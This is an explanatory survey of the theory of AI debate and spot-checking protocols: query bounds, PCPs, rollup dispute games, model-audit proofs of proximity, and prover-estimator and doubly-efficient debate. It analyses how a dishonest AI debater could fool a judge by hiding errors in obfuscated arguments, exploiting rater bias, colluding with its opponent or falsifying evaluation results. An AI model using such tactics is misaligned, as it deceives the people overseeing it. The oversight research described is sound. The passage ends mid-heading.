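The law counts queries to the transcript and queries to the evidence together. In the ledger dispute, the judge's reach doubles when Bob's pointer is one bit longer, because Bob can then pick out one invoice among 2,048 instead of 1,024. Opening a second invoice adds nothing, because the first has already settled the dispute. The doubling is therefore no reason to expect a judge with five checks to catch many more lies than a judge with one. If five checks do help in practice, it is because the debate has departed from the ideal, for example because a debater pointed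 to the wrong place.

Letting the judge choose at random where to look barely lowers the minimum number of queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time needs at least log n − 3 queries for n bits of evidence, or about 17 for a million bits. With fewer, the judge could reach less than an eighth of the evidence. For each of the other bits, some transcript fits two inputs with opposite answers, so the judge gets one of them wrong.

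Little is known about how many queries beyond the minimum a hard question needs. If someone proved that a question needs log n + 6 queries, the bound from cross-examination would give log n + 6 ≤ log(size) + 3, so any circuit for the question would need at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared, the best proven lower bound for a specific problem in NP was about 5n gates. Progress on such bounds is slow, so proving that some problem in NP takes 26 queries rather than 20 on a million-bit input would have been a breakthrough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that either all feasible calculations can be judged with very few queries, or debate offers a new way to prove that some of them need large circuits.

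### What the result assumes

The theorems apply to debaters with unlimited computing power. The ledger dispute requires little computing power, since Alice and Bob only have to count to 1,024. But PSPACE also includes the problem of deciding who wins a long game of Go with perfect play, and Bob has to find an error in Alice's analysis before he can point to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the judge's work stays logarithmic when debaters have limited computing power. Li and colleagues note that an earlier protocol designed for such debaters solves a narrower class of problems.

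The judge also relies completely on the opponent. Only Bob looks at the 1,023 invoices that the judge leaves closed, so if he misses an error, the judge misses it too. If Bob can see only the first 512 invoices, Alice can put all ten of her false claims in the other half, and Bob's silence about them no longer counts as conceding them. Likewise, the unused pixel check is evidence only if Bob can see the whole photograph and wants to win. If he would rather help Alice, one check protects the judge no better than none, because Bob chooses where it goes.

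The evidence must also be exact, and the judge must read it correctly. Suppose the ink has faded on ten of the 1,024 invoices, so that the judge would take them for unpaid although the company has paid them. A judge who opened an invoice at random would be misled about 1% of the time. But if Alice is honest and Bob is lying, Bob can look for a faded invoice and lead the judge to it, so he can win every time. A single check is therefore only as reliable as the least reliable item, because a dishonest debater chooses which item the judge sees. The danger is greater when the check requires human judgement, such as deciding whether a dinner was a business expense.

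The proofs are still valid, but they show little about how often language models will meet their conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, and they ask whether debates between real models show the logarithmic scaling at all.

### Dispute games on blockchains

One kind of system in use today comes close to meeting the conditions. An optimistic rollup is a network that processes transactions away from a main blockchain such as Ethereum, where computing is expensive, and posts only the results to the main chain. Ethereum accepts a posted result unless somebody disputes it in time. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) traces the dispute procedure back to the work on handing calculations to untrusted servers. According to *BoLD*, the protocol documentation for Arbitrum, a large rollup, a dispute can cover up to 2²⁶ blocks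 of transactions with up to 2⁴² steps in each. The parties halve this range up to 68 times until they disagree about a single instruction, which Ethereum then runs itself. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* narrows disputes in the same way. Ethereum doesn't store the rollup's memory, so a party has to supply the 32 bytes that the instruction reads. The party also supplies 59 short codes that let Optimism's contract check those bytes against a fingerprint of the entire memory, so it can't pass off false data as genuine. The calculation gives the same result whoever runs it, and anyone with the data can repeat it, so an honest party can find the faulty step. According to Arbitrum, a single honest party will always win unless the contract has a critical bug. Its protocol went live on Ethereum in February 2025, and *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who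 got a false result accepted could have stolen about $10 billion. Although the referee does little work, the debaters may need a lot of money. Under Optimism's standard settings, the two sides together have to deposit about 691 ether, Ethereum's currency, to carry a dispute through all 73 levels.

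## What proofs show about random spot checks

In cross-examination, Bob decides which facts the judge checks. A judge with no opposing debater can pick facts at random, as auditors often do. Suppose a company's records hold a million facts and somebody has altered one of them. Twenty random checks have a 0.002% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950,000 facts.

Random checks are more likely to catch a lie that alters more of the facts. If 1% of the facts are altered, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. Twenty checks all miss with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the judge finds an altered fact 18% of the time. With 300 checks, the judge finds one 95% of the time, and this would be about the same for a billion facts because only the altered share matters. In general, when a share ε of the facts is altered, the judge needs about 3/ε checks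 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

A careful liar alters as little as possible, and one false fact or step is often enough to change an answer, so a random spot check can easily miss the lie. Theorists addressed this problem by requiring the liar to write in a form where even the smallest lie alters a large share of the text.

### Spreading a lie over the whole text

Suppose Alice has to record which of ten invoices the company has paid. Ten bits would be enough, but in one redundant code she lists all 1,024 possible groups of invoices, including the empty group, and records whether each contains an odd or even number of paid invoices. To lie about one invoice, she has to change the entry for every group that contains it, which is half the table. Lying about several invoices also changes exactly half the entries. If the judge could compare her table with the true one, checking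 one random entry would expose the lie half the time, and checking twenty would miss it less than once in a million tries.

Alice might also write a table that fits no set of invoices. To test for this, the judge picks two groups at random and looks up their entries, along with the entry for the group of invoices that are in exactly one of them. In a genuine table, the third entry is odd exactly when one of the first two is odd and the other is even. A table that nearly always passes this test must be close to a genuine one.

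The drawback is length, since thirty invoices would need more than a billion entries. Codes based on polynomials are far shorter. The writer treats the original bits as the values of a low-degree polynomial at certain points and also lists its values at many other points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small share of the points, so a small change to the original bits again changes almost every entry.

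In 1992, theorists used codes like these to prove the PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof for a colouring problem. Alice claims that she can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. If she shows her colouring, it may be right at every link but one, and in a large network a judge who checks a few random links will almost certainly miss the bad one. But she can rewrite her proof so that the judge needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however large the network is. An honest Alice with a correct colouring always convinces the judge. If no correct colouring exists, the judge rejects whatever she writes at least half the time, and twenty repetitions reduce the risk of being fooled to less than one in a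 million. The theorem covers every question in NP, because each can be turned into a colouring problem.

The rewritten proof is longer than the original, but the increase is now small. *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT via Code-to-PCP Holography* (2026) shows that a proof of O(n log n) bits is enough for a circuit with n gates and wires. Nobody knows whether a length proportional to n is possible.

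### Sampling a debate

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) presents a version of the PCP theorem for debates, which they had first presented in 1993. The paper introduces the idea with the example of a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two political candidates. In the formal version, two debaters take turns writing on a tape. The judge then flips coins to choose a few places on the tape and reads only those. Condon and colleagues proved that a judge who flips O(log n) coins and reads O(1) bits of the debate, a number that doesn't grow with the question, can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

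The judge flips coins to choose which parts of the debate to read, and O(log n) flips are enough to reach any part of a transcript of polynomial length. If the right answer is "yes", the debater who argues for it can win every time. If it is "no", the opponent can keep the judge's chance of error to a half or less, and repeating the sampling lowers it further. Reading more of the debate wouldn't let the judge settle more questions, because a judge with O(log n) coin flips would still be limited to PSPACE even after reading every bit.

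Sampling an ordinary debate this way would probably fail, since a single sentence can decide the debate and the judge would probably miss it. Condon and colleagues change how the debaters write. Roughly, each debater repeats all the earlier moves along with the new one, so the judge has to check only a fixed number of turns. The debaters also write their turns in a redundant code, so the judge needs to read only a few bits of each turn checked. At the end, the debater arguing for "yes" adds a checkable proof that an ordinary judge would have ruled for "yes" after reading the whole debate. The opponent could prevent such a proof by writing gibberish, so the proof may instead show that the opponent encoded a move incorrectly.

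This repetition makes the debates very long. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* (2011), Drucker estimated that the approach at least cubes the size of a problem, even with the best checkable proofs then available. An ordinary error-correcting code protects one long message, but a debate may have many short turns, and changing one can change everything that follows. Drucker replaced the repetition with a code that Braverman and Rao had designed for two people talking over a noisy line, which still works when noise corrupts nearly an eighth of the bits.

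The code makes the debate "stable", meaning that if the right answer is "no", the honest debater can ensure that a fixed share of the whole transcript would have to change before an ordinary judge would say "yes". Random spot checks can detect a gap that large. Since the debaters might ignore the code, Drucker adds a short debate about whether one of them has followed it. If an ordinary judge's calculation takes s gates, the new transcript has about s bits times some power of log s, and the judge still reads a fixed number of them.

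### Why this judge can beat the logarithm

A fixed number of bits is consistent with the logarithmic lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved for judges who make random choices, because the two results count different things. Condon and colleagues, like Drucker, give the judge the entire input and count only the bits the judge reads from the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits the judge reads from the evidence. Their proof depends on a bit of evidence that the judge doesn't read, so it doesn't apply to a judge who has the whole input.

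If the evidence is a million bits long, the judge of a sampled debate therefore needs all of it and a few bits of transcript, whereas the judge in cross-examination reads at most two bits of the evidence. The 1995 theorem is about a judge who can see the whole source. It saves the judge from reading a long argument, which is useful when the question is short and the reasoning is long, as in a game of Go. It would be little help when the evidence itself is long, as with a warehouse full of invoices.

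The judge can also sample the evidence. *Quantum Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2026) reviews a version of the PCP theorem, called a PCP of proximity, in which each test reads a fixed number of bits from the evidence and the written proof together. However, the judge can no longer expect to catch every false claim. Each test's guaranteed chance of catching one is proportional to δ, the share of the evidence that would have to change for the claim to be true. When δ is 1%, the judge may need hundreds of tests.

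### One prover and a judge who cannot read the evidence

The same limit applies when the judge can question Alice instead of reading a finished proof. Theorists call a single AI or person in this role a prover, and the method an interactive proof of proximity. Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, gives the definition. Some set of inputs has the property that Alice claims, such as all ledgers with exactly 600 paid invoices. An input is ε-far from the property if more than a share ε of its bits would have to change to put it in that set. The judge may open individual bits and exchange messages with Alice, and two conditions must hold:

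- If the input has the property, an honest Alice can make the judge accept with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the input is ε-far from the property, the judge rejects with a probability of at least 2/3, whatever Alice does.

Neither condition covers an input that lacks the property but comes close to having it. Given such an input, Alice can pick the nearest ledger for which her claim would be true and answer every question as an honest prover would if that ledger were real. The judge can catch her only by opening an invoice on which the two ledgers differ. This is the identical-transcript argument with one prover instead of two debaters. If the ledgers differ on one invoice in a million, a judge who makes a few thousand checks will almost never open an invoice that differs. The judge needs on the order of 1/ε checks even to reject inputs that are ε-far.

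In the simplest protocol, Alice copies out all the evidence, and the judge compares about 1/ε random places with the original and works out the answer from the copy. For a million bits, this means reading a million bits of transcript. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, found a way to shorten Alice's messages for every question that a shallow circuit can answer, where shallow means that the depth grows only as a power of log n. Their method lets the judge trade checks against communication. Leaving out smaller factors, the rule is

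checks × bits sent by Alice ≈ n

which for a million bits of evidence gives the following figures.

| Checks of the evidence | Bits sent by Alice | Smallest share of altered evidence the judge can reliably catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

The trade-off is between how much Alice has to state and how many checks the judge has to make. The judge uses a series of random questions to reduce Alice's claim about the ledger to claims about particular values in a redundant encoding of it. The judge cannot compute these values without reading the whole ledger. But if Alice is lying and has to state enough of them, any ledger that fits them all must differ from the real one in many places, so random checks can find a difference. Ruling out every ledger within 10,000 changes of the real one requires many values, because there are so many such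 ledgers, but about 100 checks are then enough to find a difference. Ruling out only those within 100 changes requires fewer values, but the judge then needs about 10,000 checks.

The table leaves out large factors. According to Goldreich, the number of values also grows with log n, which raises it from 10,000 to about 200,000 for a million bits, and other factors raise it further. With only a million bits, the method may save nothing over having Alice copy out the evidence. It also takes many rounds of questions. Rothblum and colleagues have a two-round protocol, but it needs roughly n^(3/4) checks and as many bits of communication, or about 32,000 of each for a million bits.

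Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no protocol can improve much on the overall trade-off, because for some questions in this class the number of checks multiplied by the amount of communication must be at least proportional to n. Other questions are much easier, such as whether most of the bits are 1.

### Auditing a model with its owner's help

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) applies these proofs to the testing of AI models. In the paper's setting, a developer claims, for example, that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts. An auditor wants to accept the claim if it is off by at most one percentage point and reject it if it is off by more than two. The gap between these limits, g, is one point, or 0.01. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, or 10,000, because the error of an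 average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

With the developer's help, the auditor needs to run only about 1/g, or 100, evaluations. (Both figures leave out constant factors.) In the simplest version, the auditor chooses 10,000 random test cases, and the developer evaluates the model on all of them and reports each result. The auditor checks that the average fits the claim, then repeats about 100 of the evaluations, chosen at random. If the claim is off by more than two points, the honest results won't fit it, so the developer has to falsify at least about 1% of them, and the auditor will probably catch a false result among the 100 repeats. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce the auditor's work below the order of 1/g, or the total work below the order of 1/g².

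Collecting the test cases is a separate task. If they have to come from real users, the auditor still needs about 10,000 fresh ones, however much the developer helps. If a public program generates them, the auditor has to produce only about 100. The parties can draw the random seed from a lottery held after the developer has fixed the model, and any number of auditors can then reuse the developer's 10,000 results. This guarantee is weaker, because generated prompts may misrepresent real users, especially small groups of them. The proof also doesn't cover a developer who changes the model after learning the test cases.

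Couteau and colleagues also allow the two sides to score answers differently, as people do when they judge whether an answer is harmful. The usable gap shrinks by twice the average disagreement. With a gap of five points and an average disagreement of one, the usable gap is three points, and the auditor needs about 56 evaluations instead of about 20. If the average disagreement reaches two and a half points, the guarantee no longer holds.

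### What a second prover adds

An opponent adds less than one might expect when the judge holds all the evidence. Irving and colleagues show that a judge can answer questions in NP with a single AI and in PSPACE with debate, but their single AI only gives the judge a solution to check. Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge who can ask one prover random questions also reaches PSPACE. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, obtained the same result for debates that the judge only samples. One debater can flip coins for every move, and the judge still needs to read only a fixed number of bits.

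Shamir's method requires the whole calculation to be written out in exact mathematical terms. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that it fails when the calculation requires lookups in an outside source, such as the web or a person's opinion, whereas the 2018 theorem about debate still holds. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient one-prover method can handle every such calculation. If the result depends on every lookup being right, the judge has to repeat them all.

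Chen, Kalai and Xi show that one prover is enough when the calculation is "robust", meaning the result stays the same even if a small share ε of the lookups is wrong. In their simplest protocol, the prover, Alice, does all the lookups and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits her to the answers. She then proves that the result follows from them. The judge picks on the order of 1/ε answers at random, has her reveal them, and looks up those facts independently. If they all match, most of the other answers are probably right, and the few that aren't can't change the result. This protocol is secure only if Alice lacks the computing power to break the fingerprint.

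Small differences in wording can determine whether a question is robust. Suppose again that the company has paid 590 of its 1,024 invoices. Alice has no opponent, and she marks every invoice as paid or unpaid. The judge reads all her marks, then opens a random selection of only those invoices where a false mark would help her. For example, if she is overstating the number paid, the judge opens only invoices she marked as paid.

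| Alice's false claim | False marks she needs | Invoices to open for a two-in-three chance of catching her | Invoices to open if Bob points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most half are paid | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| Exactly 600 are paid | 10 | 62 | 1 |
| Exactly 591 are paid | 1 | 394 | 1 |

With Bob in the debate, the judge always catches her lie, however small. Debate's advantage over a single prover grows with the number of invoices. For about a million invoices, the halving debate takes one check and about 250 bits of transcript, while a judge with one prover would have to open most of the invoices she marked as paid to catch an error of a single invoice.

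A judge can also get exact answers if someone trustworthy puts the evidence into a redundant code beforehand. In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), the judge doesn't know the input but can read one random value from such an encoding. If one of the two competing provers is honest, the judge gets the right answer with only a small probability of error. An earlier method achieves similar accuracy with a single prover, so the second prover mainly saves rounds and communication. It also lets the judge reach the right verdict when one prover cheats, whereas a lone prover who cheats can leave the judge knowing only that something went wrong. Reading the encoded value is different from spot-checking one invoice, because the value depends on every bit of the evidence and someone has to read all of it first.

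Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. Bob's pointer can replace hundreds of random checks only if he can see the evidence and wants to win. Random checks don't depend on him, so they would still catch Alice in a large lie if he were on her side, and a dishonest Bob couldn't steer them towards an invoice too faded to read correctly.

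## What proofs show when each check rests on fallible human judgement

So far, a check has meant reading something exact, such as a pixel or the amount on an invoice. But in many disputes, somebody has to judge whether, for example, a dinner was a business expense, a contract clause is acceptable, or a study has a serious flaw. In the theory, a human-judgement oracle then replaces the exact fact. The oracle is a black box, so the judge and the debaters can use a person's answers but can't see how the person reaches them.

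### Why one AI can no longer prove its case cheaply

Suppose Alice claims that a certain lawyer would approve all 1,000 sentences of a contract, but the lawyer would object to sentence 613. Alice has no opponent, and the judge can ask the lawyer about only a few sentences. As with the ledgers, Alice can describe a lawyer who differs from the real one only in approving sentence 613, and the judge can catch her only by asking the real lawyer about that sentence.

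The redundant codes behind the PCP theorem don't help when each check rests on human judgement, because they depend on turning a calculation into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas also have values when x is 5 or 12, and the judge catches small lies by testing the calculation at such points. The text of a sentence is also a string of zeros and ones, but a person can't judge a sentence whose first bit is 5, because no such sentence exists.

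Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that both the PCP theorem and Shamir's theorem about a single prover are false once a calculation may consult a black box. A single prover is still enough for robust calculations, and Chen, Kalai and Xi found that it is also enough when the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. In that case the judge needs to call the black box only once. Programmers can convert a database into that form, but nobody knows how to do the same for a lawyer's judgement.

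The contract is easy to judge when there is an opponent. If Bob knows that the lawyer would object to sentence 613, he points it out, and the judge asks the lawyer about only that sentence.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras built a general method on this idea in 2023, called doubly-efficient debate. The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In the 2023 method, the honest debater needs to do only polynomial work, even against a liar with unlimited power, and the judge does far less. The method uses cross-examination, but some steps require human judgement, and for those Alice also has to write down the answer she expects from the person. The debaters' work grows slightly faster than the length of the argument, but the number of times the person is consulted stays constant.

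The debaters also need thousands of human judgements to write and examine the argument, but they predict these from what they have learned about people, so only the judge's calls take up a person's time. After training, developers would run the debates without any human judge and accept Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding any with a clear flaw. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

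The number of raters depends on K, which measures how much small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most K × δ. Suppose people approve each of a contract's 1,000 sentences 99.9% of the time, independently. The chance that they approve every sentence is 37%. If the approval rate for each sentence drops to 99.8%, that chance falls to 14%. A drop of 0.1 percentage points per sentence therefore lowers the final probability by 23 points, so K is at least 230. If only most of the sentences needed approval, the same drop would make almost no difference.

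The number of calls grows with K², so it is constant only when K doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the published protocol tests Alice's estimate to within one part in 600, and its formula gives about 20 million calls. A person who always gives the same answer to the same question has to answer only once.

The theorems rest on three demanding assumptions. A person must be able, at least in principle, to check the entire argument once Alice has written it out. The debaters must predict people's answers very accurately. Those answers must also be right, or right on average in the probabilistic version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people answer some questions wrongly.

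### When nobody can find the mistake

Writing out everything gives up much of the appeal of debate, which was supposed to explore one path through an enormous tree of arguments. Halving a dispute does follow one path, but Bob has to know which half contains the error. With invoices, he can find out by counting. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that when people debated physics questions, the honest debater often couldn't tell where the error was, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

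Their simplest illustration uses a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and nobody knows a fast way to find that out on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in the same way. After about a thousand guesses, he will almost certainly have reached a number that really isn't a factor, so the judge rules for Alice even though the judge's check is accurate.

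Doubly-efficient debate blocks this trick because Alice would have to write out every possible factor she has ruled out, and there are far too many. But it also blocks honest arguments that are too long to write out.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example itself would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain why a missing factor is so hard to find. They worried more about ordinary questions, such as those about an iceberg or a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, they could construct false arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has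 assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

Honest arguments could look as complicated as dishonest ones. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a final claim to rule for the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can give a judge reason to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This means the argument must either be short or fail only if many of its parts are wrong.

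### Asking for probabilities

A debater who can't find an error may still know how likely each claim is to contain it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies this idea in a protocol where Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. A person judges the last claim. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size.

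Suppose Alice's false conclusion rests on 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one, and it is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Alice no longer benefits from hiding the error from Bob if she can't find it either.

An honest Alice can run into the same difficulty. If all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still insist that one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can again show only that his estimate for each claim is off by one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish her sound argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

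Honest provers therefore need stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if errors of at most ε in the probability of each supporting claim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For 100 claims that must all be true, ρ is 100. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob always loses more when Alice catches him than he gained by lying earlier. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras defined stability incorrectly in the first version of their paper, which left an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

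The protocol protects against a lying Alice even when her argument is unstable, but only on average across many questions. Bob's effort also grows exponentially with the number of claims he has to assess at once. For ten claims, the bound on his work includes a factor of about a billion. The proof constructs a suitable Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers, which developers wouldn't have, so they would have to rely on training to produce him.

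Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an obfuscated argument to a program with all its logic in one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it has bugs without being able to find them, and the programmer may not know where they are either. In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it solved the examples from 2020, because its stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors build up, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving added in the same discussion that the two debaters must have similar knowledge, because if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, she can avoid it.

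An early attempt to train debaters this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning on questions about long passages, and the debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what debaters can learn through training. But they used copies of a model with only about a billion parameters, and they trained Bob to give accurate probabilities rather than to beat Alice. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the protocol would work with strong models.

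### Letting Bob reject fragile arguments

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob needs to know only how much the conclusion depends on each claim, so he doesn't have to find the error or estimate any probabilities.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice labels each paper as supporting or not supporting the assumption, and her labels put two thirds of them in favour. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half of the papers really support it. At least one sixth of all the papers must then have false "supporting" labels. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds that she labelled as supporting, and his chance of picking a false label is at least

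(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need to know which labels are false. Alice labels 66 of the 99 papers as supporting, and at least 17 of those labels must be false, so if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of finding a false one.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false label would overturn the majority, so a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. In the new protocol, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once, even if all her labels are correct. An honest Alice therefore has to find a less sensitive argument.

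The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which is also written ρ because it turns out to be the same quantity as in the definition of stability. A sensitive block is a set of labels that would change the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Bob gives each label i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total:

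ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

where q is the number of labels. Bob picks each label with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false labels form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so his chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ.

For the 66 papers, every block contains at least 17 "supporting" labels. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. In a large literature where Alice claims exactly two thirds, ρ is 4. For 50 papers out of 99, a single label is a block, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

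The weights are useful when some claims matter more than others. Suppose the conclusion also requires one key trial to be sound. That trial is a block by itself and needs a weight of 1, which raises ρ to about 4.9. Bob now picks the trial about one time in five, compared with one time in 67 if he chose evenly among the trial and the 66 papers.

The full protocol repeats this step. Whether a paper is correct may itself depend on 99 smaller claims, each of which depends on 99 more.

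1. Alice breaks the current claim into smaller claims and gives an answer to each. Her answers must support what she has already said, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using his weights, and it becomes the current claim.
4. After d levels, a person answers the remaining question. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

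If Alice starts with a false conclusion, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of reaching another false claim at each level, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Repeating the debate on the order of ρᵈ × log n times, where n is the length of the question in bits, makes the risk of missing her lie very small. An honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim, and whose arguments stay within the limit, wins every time whatever Bob does. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for each debater on every question, which is a stronger guarantee than that of prover-estimator debate, which holds on average.

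### Who does the work

With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρᵈ is 64. If every claim rests on 99 others, there are 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom of the argument. Neither number directly measures how much work a person has to do.

In one run of the protocol, a person answers a single question. Alice must answer 99 claims at each of three levels, or 297 in all, which may take a lot of research. Bob does a calculation at each level. But one run may have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so it could take 191 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it.

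| Method | Questions a person answers | Claims Alice must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate over the full argument | 1 | 970,299 at the bottom level |
| One run of the new protocol | 1 | 297 |
| 191 runs of the new protocol | 191 | Up to 56,727 |

The 2023 method needs fewer human judgements than the new protocol. But the new protocol saves the debaters' effort, which matters when the full argument is too long even for an AI to write out. The number of judgements also leaves out some human work, because people must be able to see easily that each breakdown of a claim is valid.

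In training, each debate can provide one reward, so developers don't have to settle one question before moving on to the next. But a lying Alice may lose only one debate in 64, while an honest Alice loses none, so developers may have to run many debates before the difference affects what she learns.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If ρ is at least 4 at every step and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker must ask at least 52 of them to be right 90% of the time. In general, the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. The proof again uses two cases that look alike. Whatever questions the checker tends to ask, some set of answers would reverse the conclusion, and the checker will probably miss it.

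This lower limit counts Bob's and the judge's questions together, so it doesn't show that a person has to answer all 52. If Bob can predict people's answers accurately, he could do most of the searching himself and bring the person only a claim he expects to be false. The limit also assumes that Bob learns about the bottom-level claims only by asking. If Bob is an expert who recognises the bad paper without asking, he can point straight to it, and one check is again enough.

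### When the person is wrong

The new protocol treats the person's answers as correct by definition, so an honest Alice gives the same answers as the person, including any mistakes. A stable argument can tolerate some of these mistakes. If 66 of 99 papers really support the assumption, the person would have to misjudge at least 17 of them before the majority changed.

Random mistakes make it harder to tell who is lying. If the person answering the bottom-level questions gets 2% of them wrong at random, an honest Alice loses about 2% of the runs, and a liar may lose only 3.5%. A judge who treated one loss in 191 runs as proof of lying would wrongly conclude that an honest Alice was lying about 98% of the time. Telling the two loss rates apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,300 runs. Asking several people each question can help. If nine people are each right 80% of the time and make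 mistakes independently, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with, because a larger group makes them too. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people always found claims with a positive tone more probable. Alice writes the claims, so she could use the bias to trap Bob, who would have to either disagree with the people or contradict himself. Irving replied that systematic bias was a big issue and could make a result unsafe even if people examined every branch of the argument.

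### How fragility sets the budget

If a person or Bob must search for the flaw at random, the number of questions depends mainly on the smallest number of errors that can overturn the conclusion. The figures below are for three levels with 99 claims at each step, with ρ rounded up to a whole number.

| What Alice claims at each step | False answers needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
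| A majority, with all 99 in favour | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| A majority, with 66 in favour | 17 | 4 | 64 |
| A majority, with 55 in favour | 6 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A majority, with 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 claims are true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

In the last row, random search is no better than reading everything. Breaking a fragile argument into smaller steps doesn't help Alice. If she repeatedly halves a dispute over 1,024 invoices, each step rests on two claims and ρ is only 2, but over ten levels the factors multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Bob then needs about 1,024 checks if he has to guess, compared with one if he can count the invoices.

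A conclusion that has a fragile argument may also have a stable one, though. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom, but they leave open how often people can find such evidence and recognise that it is independent. Mathematical proofs usually need every step. For those, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having the debaters write proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for claims that rest on looser evidence. A contract may also need every sentence, but no computer can check whether a lawyer would approve it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma. In such a document, a few calls are enough for the judge only if Bob can find the comma.

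## What game theory shows about a listener who can check only a few facts

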